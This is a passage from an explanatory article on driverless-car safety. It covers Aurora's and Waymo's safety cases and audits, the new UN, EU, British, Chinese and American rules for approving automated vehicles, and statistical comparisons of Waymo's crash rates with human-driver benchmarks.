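That percentage measures completed work rather than remaining risk, since the last 3% may include the hardest claims. A case can also close even if some tests failed. When the system fails a requirement, Aurora can fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the board can accept the risk as it is. Accepting it may be sensible for a minor defect, but the public would learn more from the list of accepted risks than from the fact that the case is closed.

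### Who checks the argument

At both Aurora and Waymo, the people who approve a launch work for the company that wants to launch. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) said that "just trust us" would not win public acceptance, and described Aurora's published claims as a response. But Aurora published a list of claims, not the full safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) likewise sets out Waymo's method without the full evidence. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by The Verge Today, said that companies typically share actual safety cases with regulators, because the cases often contain "sensitive and business-critical information".

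This is a fair reason to withhold software designs but a weaker reason to withhold test results. A reader of the fragment about night detection would need to know how many children were in the recordings and how many encounters the network failed, and neither number would help a competitor copy the network.

Even a reviewer with full access is reading an argument that the developer built to reach a particular conclusion. If a manager asks a team for evidence that the car detects pedestrians at night, the team will naturally collect successful detections. It would look for harder cases, such as children in dark coats under broken street lights, if the manager asked which pedestrians the car misses. Aurora's report on fatal crashes shows how one-sided evidence can look convincing. In simulations of 29 past crashes on Aurora's route, its software replaced the driver who had started the conflict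 and avoided every crash. Like Waymo's similar result, this provides little evidence about crashes that only a computer would cause.

A reviewer also can't judge a safety case simply by finding each claim plausible, because small doubts add up over many claims. If a conclusion depended on 550 independent claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 58%. Real claims overlap and many aren't essential, so the true figure could be much higher.

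Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo tries to limit bias by having the safety case written by a team that did not develop or carry out the evaluations it describes. Staff who run the evaluations check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separation is useful, although everyone involved works for Waymo. The writers also search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a conclusion might be false even though the evidence for it is correct.

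Both companies have also hired outside auditors. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme over several months. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an international standard and the best practice of an industry consortium, AVSC. They audited how Waymo creates and manages its safety case. This does not confirm that its cars are safe, because a company can follow a good procedure and still overlook a kind of pedestrian.

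Aurora's audit examined the content more closely. Edge Case (2026), a company that assesses autonomous systems, spent three months reviewing the structure of the whole case and examining claims it chose itself, and concluded that the evidence supported those claims. Its announcement doesn't give the size of the sample, which affects how likely the audit was to find unsound claims. If 10 of 550 claims were unsound, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten 38% of the time. An auditor who concentrates on the most dangerous claims can do better than a random sample.

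The audit's independence is also limited. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that Urmson has no part in choosing projects or reviewing reports. Aurora also contributed to AVSC guidance on safety cases, and Edge Case used AVSC guidance as one of its criteria for the audit. An auditor that the developer neither paid nor helped govern would provide stronger evidence, though these ties don't show that the findings are wrong.

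Auditors also lack an established method for evaluating safety cases. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, says that much more effort has gone into constructing the cases than into finding ways to evaluate them. Wagner proposes a three-stage assessment that includes comparing the argument with expert-reviewed cases, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and grading the quality of the evidence. Wagner has used it on cases from several developers while their systems were in development and they could still correct gaps cheaply. Another proposal, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), uses those two standards to cover what ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave out.

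Comparing a safety case with earlier ones works well for finding a claim that one developer forgot, but not one that every developer forgot. Experience on the road can expose a claim that they all missed. As Waymo gradually rolls out each release, it compares the release's performance with the predictions that the board relied on. If developers published those predictions before each launch, outsiders could make the same comparison without seeing the confidential parts of the case.

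## What regulators require before a driverless car may operate

Countries differ on whether anyone outside the company must examine a safety case before the cars carry passengers. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority must test and approve a car model before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles (Sidley, a law firm, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*). The federal regulator acts afterwards if it finds a violation or a dangerous defect.

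### One car under both systems

Suppose a company builds a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, for city streets with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour. Nobody has noticed that, on wet nights, its perception system often misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden behind a parked car. This fault would injure someone about once every 5 million miles.

Under type approval, the company gives an authority its documents and test results, and the authority may also run its own tests. A few days of test drives would almost certainly not reveal the fault. But a reviewer could ask how many partly hidden pedestrians the company had recorded on wet nights, and withhold approval if there were only twelve. If no reviewer asks, the car is approved and sold with the fault.

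Under self-certification, the company checks the car against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection, and declares that it complies. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). No federal official therefore has to check how the car performs on wet nights, and a fault in those conditions comes to light through crashes. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, the fault would injure someone about every 33 days. If investigators need five similar crashes to recognise a pattern, that would take about five and a half months. A fleet of 20 cars would take more than four years to produce even one such injury. Enforcement that relies on crashes therefore works fastest on large fleets, where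 an undetected fault also does the most harm.

Most places combine the two systems to some extent.

| Where | Who decides | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authority | Audit of the company, safety case, tests, reports from the road | Before sale, from early 2027 |
| European Union, under its own rules | Approval authority of a member state | Company documents and tests | Before sale; national law then governs use on the road |
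| Britain | National government, with local consent for taxi-like services | Whether the car can drive safely and legally by itself | Before use; full scheme planned for 2027 |
| China | Industry ministry for the model, cities for driverless services | Documents, tests and local trials | Before sale and before each stage of a service |
| United States, federal | Manufacturer, whom the regulator can challenge | Vehicle standards, then crash reports and investigations | Manufacturer certifies before sale; regulator acts later |
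| California | Motor vehicle department, and utilities commission for taxi services | Test record and company documents | Before supervised testing, driverless testing and deployment |

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving that share a technical foundation. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech describes it as a non-binding template that each country can choose whether to turn into national law. Both cover systems at Level 3 and above.

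A company must run a safety management system from the first design until the last car leaves service. This is a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding hazards, deciding on releases and handling problems. Sidley notes that internal and external auditors must check the system periodically. The robotaxi company would have to show, for example, who can stop a release and how it handles near-miss reports.

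The company must then present a safety case demonstrating that the car poses no unreasonable risk within a stated operational design domain (ODD). The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads. The simulator must meet credibility criteria, so the company can't count simulated drives on rainy nights unless it shows that simulated rain affects the cameras roughly as real rain does.

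An authority can also run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal on how to choose them. Under the proposal, the assessor can start from a claim in the safety case, use simulation if the simulator is suitable, and test inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its edge or beyond it. For example, if the company claims its robotaxi stops safely when fog sets in, the assessor can test it in fog even though fog is outside the ODD.

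After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each car must have a data recorder. These duties matter more for a driverless car than for an ordinary one, because the manufacturer may change the software every few weeks and a review before sale covers only the first version.

The rules for the driving itself are short and contain no numbers. The main one, as quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The car must also detect and respond to relevant objects, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid.

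### The competent and careful driver

As a general standard, both UN rules require an ADS to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers account for a third of the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the United States. Without them, the rate would be about 51. A robotaxi with a rate of 60 would be safer than the average driver but would fail the UN standard.

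In practice, the outcome depends on how the manufacturer defines the careful driver. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats the standard as a general concept and does not favor any approach to interpreting it. Manufacturers explain their own interpretation. They can compare the car with a reference driver, as Waymo does with its NIEON model, assess particular behaviors, or do both. They can also use crash data from human drivers if they select and process it appropriately.

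This flexibility is reasonable because no researcher has found a single correct benchmark, but it allows two authorities to reach different conclusions about the same car. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the authority that is easiest to satisfy. An overall comparison can also hide a specific weakness, such as the robotaxi's weakness on wet nights.

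### Why the rules contain few pass-or-fail tests

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the UN rules for automated vehicles rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group contributed evidence to the rules, called this "a departure from traditional vehicle regulations" (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026).

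Fixed tests have three weaknesses. Developers can train a network on a known test, as they could with Euro NCAP's child dummy. A test that suits a robotaxi may make no sense for a lorry that drives only on motorways. And even a hundred track scenarios would cover very few of the rare situations that occur on the road. A reviewer who can question the whole argument has a better chance of finding a gap the company overlooked.

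The disadvantage is that nobody can say in advance what is good enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, supported adoption of the Global Technical Regulation but objected to much of its wording. It said the regulation compares the car with a careful driver but defines neither a baseline nor a method for demonstrating equivalence. It called the ban on causing collisions unachievable because sensors can be blocked and braking has limits. It also complained that the simulation rules are too prescriptive because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff.

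These complaints are compatible, because the rules are detailed about how a company must work but vague about how well its car must drive. The lack of a minimum performance standard is the more serious problem. An authority that wants to refuse a car can't point to a required detection rate or crash rate that the car failed to meet, and a company that has followed every procedure will probably contest the refusal. But companies could easily train their cars to pass the measurable tests the Alliance prefers, unless the authority kept changing them.

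AAMVA (2026), which represents American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, asked the federal government to require approval in advance, an independent review of each safety case and a public summary. An independent review would avoid the weakness of Waymo's and Aurora's audits, in which the developer hired the auditor. A public summary would help outsiders only if it included test results, which companies could try to withhold as confidential.

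The Alliance also objected to the reporting thresholds. One covers injuries that need "medical attention", which the Alliance thinks could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another covers cars that need a tow, and a minor impact that breaks a sensor might immobilise a driverless car. Broad thresholds are useful because minor events are common enough to reveal a trend long before deaths do. But if companies interpret the thresholds differently, an authority can't use the reports to compare the companies.

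Governments are already working on gaps in the text. In October 2026, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed a British paper that found requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan proposed reviewing how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, noting that outsiders can see little of how such a system reaches a decision and that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage AI, so that an authority wouldn't have to approve each updated network again. That would save a great deal of work, but the authority would rely on the company to notice when retraining made the network worse at something.

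The list of things a car must respond to is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports a proposal to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

### When the UN rules take effect

As of December 2026, no authority can approve a car under UN Regulation No. 185 because it has not yet taken effect. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which was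 wrong for Regulation No. 185.

The vote in June established Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but the regulation has no legal force until a country adopts it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a national process and to explain in writing if it can't adopt the text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into law, partly because American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

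A guide to interpreting both rules went to the World Forum in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It creates no new obligations, but authorities will probably rely on it heavily because the rules leave so much open. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and said the true test would be experience on the road.

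### The European Union

The EU has allowed type approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022 under Regulation 2022/1426, ahead of UN rules. The European Commission reasoned that tests alone were not enough for such complex systems, so manufacturers must also document that the car is free of unreasonable risk and operate a safety management system.

Unlike the UN rules, the EU regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/r rule, demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years. The figure can serve as a target for a safety case, but an authority can't confirm that a car meets it before approving the car.

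A fleet of that size is also the most a manufacturer could register in a year, because the EU limited registrations to 1,500 vehicles of each type. The European Commission (2025) planned to lift the limit for automated valet parking in 2025 and for other uses by 2026. An amendment in March 2026 lifted it for valet parking but kept it for robotaxis.

The new valet-parking rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the car to 30 kilometres per hour (19 miles per hour) and requires it to avoid hitting anything in or crossing its path ahead. Testers place an object at set points, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop before reaching it. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

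The manufacturer specifies the size of the test object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the system can't detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer can specify a larger object, and the standard test won't expose the weakness. An authority can add scenarios, so exposing the weakness depends largely on whether its engineers question the manufacturer's choice.

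The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, criticised a draft of the 2022 regulation for a related reason. It said the tests dealt mainly with other vehicles and did not sufficiently consider pedestrians and cyclists, although the rules would allow driverless cars in cities. Such tests would be poorly suited to finding the robotaxi's wet-night fault.

National traffic law, not type approval, determines whether a car may drive without a person on a country's roads. 24 Orë's *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome* reported around the beginning of December 2026 that seven member states, including Spain, the Netherlands and Austria, had asked the Commission for harmonised rules.

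### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar standard part of national law. The government must write safety principles under which authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It can authorise a car only if the car can drive itself safely and legally. A company, rather than the person in the seat, is then responsible for how the car drives. Reviewers of a company's documents see only what the company gives them, and the Act addresses this by making it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the government or to give false information.

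Most of this is not yet in operation. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services so that companies could start pilots in 2026. To run a taxi-like service, a company needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The permits let the government learn from small services before it has to assess cars for use nationwide, but the first permits will be issued before the full system of authorisation and enforcement exists.

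In China, the national industry ministry approves vehicle models, while cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen have their own rules for driverless services and let companies advance in stages. In December 2025, the ministry gave its first conditional approvals to two Level 3 cars. One could drive itself at up to 50 kilometres per hour on certain roads in Chongqing, the other at up to 80 on certain roads in Beijing. These limits make the evidence much easier to judge, because testers can drive every permitted road many times.

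Mandatory Chinese standards for cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders have applied to new models since January 2026. They help investigators reconstruct a crash but don't set a level of driving performance. A 2024 standard with general requirements for automated driving is voluntary. In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working party that a national regulation would build on the Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If those provisions include measurable tests, China could provide the first large comparison between that approach and the UN's.

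### American vehicle standards and the Cybercab

American federal standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. They specify where controls and mirrors must be and how a brake pedal must work, so a robotaxi without a pedal can't comply with some of them as written. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a study of how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, particularly those with automated driving.

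Until the standards change, a manufacturer can ask for an exemption by showing, for example, that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Such an exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, received one in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks a permanent steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, meets every applicable standard. The company began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of cars. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will examine the data behind the certification and how much Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply to the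 car. Tesla insists that the rules on manual controls don't cover the Cybercab (DaSilva, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, 2026).

Tesla's argument has some merit, because a rule about the position of a brake pedal has little purpose in a car that nobody drives. But if each manufacturer can decide for itself which rules apply, the exemption process and its limit on numbers lose much of their point. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, calling Tesla's decision to ignore the process "gobsmacking".

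Zoox's exemption and Tesla's certification mainly concern the vehicle's equipment, and no federal standard specifically covers the ability to drive. A car can break the rule on mirrors and still detect every pedestrian. The investigation could also find that Tesla's certification was entirely proper without establishing anything about the Cybercab's perception.

### Safety recalls

NHTSA regulates driving ability mainly through safety recalls. The law forbids defects that create an unreasonable risk, even if the vehicle meets every standard. A manufacturer that discovers such a defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also open an investigation, demand data and, if necessary, order a recall. If the hypothetical robotaxi's detector misses pedestrians on wet nights, that can count as a defect even though no federal rule mentions those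 conditions.

When a driverless fleet is recalled, the repair is usually a software update, which the company can install on every car within days. Recalls of ordinary cars are much slower because many owners never take their car to a garage. However, the company doesn't need approval before installing the update, even though retraining can introduce new errors. NHTSA can investigate an inadequate repair, but it would probably learn of the problem from crashes.

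NHTSA therefore depends on prompt and complete crash reports, which it has required for automated vehicles since 2021. In 2026, it sought to renew the requirement for three years in a reduced form that, in its view, focuses on the information most important for safety. Fewer reports of minor crashes would save companies work, but NHTSA could take longer to detect a fault that seldom causes serious injury.

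The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its guidance, which will remain voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases and validation. It plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

### California's permits

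States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California comes closest to requiring approval in advance. Its DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. To run a taxi service, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. Before deploying a car, the manufacturer must certify that the car meets federal vehicle standards or has an exemption, so the dispute over the Cybercab matters in California too.

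The hypothetical company would start with safety drivers and apply again before removing them. This gives officials several chances to refuse, and each application can include experience from the previous stage. The DMV's proposal for the rules that took effect in April 2026 included a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing stages for cars, and 500,000 for heavy lorries.

Fifty thousand miles is enough to reveal basic problems, such as cars that often stop in the middle of a junction, but far too little to measure crash risk. A car as safe as a human driver would have a 91% chance of covering that distance without a reportable crash, and a car with ten times the human crash rate would still have a 39% chance. The DMV therefore has to base its decision mostly on the company's other evidence.

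California can also act after issuing a permit. A driverless car has no driver to fine, so since July 2026 police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when the car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can suspend a permit or restrict where and how the cars operate. In 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways. Such a restriction can take effect much sooner than a federal recall, and the company can keep operating on roads where officials have found no problem.

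## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Once a fleet drives without people behind the wheel, its crash record is a more direct measure of safety than any permit or test. If the fleet has had c crashes in n miles, and human drivers on similar streets have h crashes per mile, then

reduction = 1 − c/(h × n).

The arithmetic is simple, but companies report crashes under different rules than ordinary drivers do, and their cars drive on different streets. Most of the work and most of the dispute concern h.

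### Reports, miles and the human benchmark

Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. Until an amendment in June 2025, the rule covered almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. The amendment raised the threshold for damage-only crashes closer to the one at which human drivers must report a crash to the police.

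The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and without mileage data, a growing fleet appears to be getting less safe. Enrico (2026) pointed out in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the same counties. It has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that matched human drivers would appear to crash 75% more often than they do if its rate were compared with the lower figure.

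Waymo makes two further adjustments. The police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68. It also allows for the mix of streets, since dense districts have more crashes per mile:

benchmark = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …,

where w is the share of the fleet's miles in each small area and h the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown gets a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet's own rate is 2.4, it is 50% below that benchmark but only 14% below the plain average.

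To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a cyclist fell while swerving around a stopped robotaxi, the crash would not count.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published figures for 271.3 million rider-only miles, the latest release as of early December. Waymo reports reductions in crashes both as percentages and as numbers of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the underlying counts. For example, if 55 fewer crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes (55/0.948) and Waymo had 3.

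| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crash count. A fleet that has had three serious crashes could have a long-run average of anything from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. But the ranges treat the benchmark as exact, although it is not. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 700 and the reduction to 74%. The count of three could also be slightly low, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

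The reduction differs a great deal by type of crash. These are the main types in which someone was injured:

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
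| Secondary, following another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of human drivers', probably because a driver has far more control over hitting the car in front than over being hit from behind. In a smaller sample of two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had run into another vehicle twice and been struck from behind 13 times, while human drivers are in each position equally often. If the same split held for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear crashes, its cars were struck in about 76 of them, only slightly fewer than the 84 or so expected for human drivers. Nearly all of the reduction in these crashes would then come from Waymo's cars running into other vehicles less often.

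Abrupt braking can also contribute to a rear-end crash that still counts as the other driver's mistake. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for a sign of this and did not find one. Driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is fairly weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the one behind hits it.

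Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The record of zero serious crashes in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence that the fleet is safer, because human drivers would have had ten there.

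### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, carried out the main outside check. Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from the driverless figures instead of adding unreported crashes to the human ones. They merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then cut these to 736 by excluding incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a blow from a parking-gate arm.

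The three authors judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and two of them had to agree. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of those 89 happened without a human driver in the car.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
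|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| Total | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% range for the pooled reduction is 60% to 75%. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. This mismatch hardly distorted the pooled reduction, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each area gives a reduction of 67%.

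Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, so its true rate there could have been anything from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. In San Francisco, 25 crashes are enough to make some reduction likely, but it could be as small as 4%. The human rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo then drove mainly in the dense city itself, so the comparison was probably less favorable to Waymo there than elsewhere.

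The result also depends on the judgement about police reports. If Teoh and colleagues had kept only the definite cases, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. Police were also involved in 16% of the 577 crashes they rejected. Adding those to the kept crashes with recorded police involvement gives about 180, more than the 159 they kept in total. This contradicts their argument that the count was conservative because many of the kept crashes had no recorded police involvement. If the same proportions applied to Waymo's driverless incidents, its rate would still be below the human one, but by 59% instead of 68%.

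The study found that driverless cars had an injury crash rate 81% lower than human drivers, based on 14 crashes. Another seven crashes caused injuries of unknown severity or possibly none, and counting them all would make the rate 72% lower. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected for human drivers, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

### Earlier studies and insurance claims

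These results follow several years of similar ones. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles to October 2023. Jang reports that it found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. A second peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, published in 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. Claims Journal (2026) reports a 79% reduction in injury crashes, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85% reduction for serious injuries.

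The reduction in injury crashes has stayed near 80% while mileage grew almost fortyfold and the service spread to new cities. The three results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because each later total includes the earlier miles.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims, which other people make against the insurer of a car they hold responsible. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a later study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were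 86% and 90%.

Insurance claims can capture crashes that people settle without the police. They also make a car that others run into look safer, because the other driver's insurer usually pays. A fleet whose cars are mostly struck by others should therefore show a larger reduction in claims than in crashes, so the observed difference is not a sign that the crash studies were too cautious.

### How far the objections reduce the advantage

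A driverless car on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis were empty. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9% of the fleet's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is indeed also 82%.

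Jang's data allow a rough estimate of the effect. In crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, someone was hurt in 44% if the driverless car was occupied and in 14% if it was empty. The overall share was 28%, so if every car had been occupied, there would have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. Waymo's 183 would become 285, and its reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 72%. The estimate is rough because cars with passengers also take different routes at different times.

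Empty miles also raise the crash rate per passenger mile. If 47.9% of miles carry nobody, each passenger mile takes 1.92 miles of driving, so Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become 1.29 per million passenger miles. For someone who would otherwise have driven their own car, that is still 66% below the benchmark of 3.77, compared with 82% below it per mile driven.

The benchmark is the average human driver, whereas the UN rules use a competent and careful one. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for competent and careful drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If impaired and distracted drivers cause a third of human injury crashes in very few miles, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be 73% lower than that of the remaining drivers. Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless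 Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco.

The benchmark's adjustment for location affects the comparison most. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' benchmark for the urban area is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47. The remaining factor of 3.6 presumably comes mostly from the difference between the dense city and the region around it.

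At the institute's human injury rates, Waymo's miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin would have produced about 380 injury crashes. Waymo had 176, a reduction of only 53%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported injuries for human drivers, and because it ignores where in each region the cars drive. The 53% figure is useful as a lower limit on the reduction.

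Applying all three adjustments together eliminates the advantage in ordinary injury crashes, with about 275 crashes against 250 expected. The advantage in serious crashes shrinks but remains, going from 3 crashes against 58 expected to about 5 against 22. Anyone who doubts the 82% figure should therefore find the 95% figure for serious crashes more convincing, although it rests on far fewer crashes.

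**Company authorship.** Waymo's staff wrote the company's studies, and Waymo chose the benchmark. But it publishes the crash identifiers, the miles and the area weights, so others can repeat the calculation with different assumptions. Even if Waymo had reported only half of its injury crashes, the reduction from the human benchmark would still be 64%.

The institute's study was independent in its funding and judgements, but its mileage and crash descriptions came from Waymo. Two of its three authors had also worked with Waymo staff to write guidelines for such research. The descriptions can be misleading. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from them. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7, apparently because it followed the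 company's wording. Companies can also omit information. NHTSA penalised Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, for not fully reporting a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

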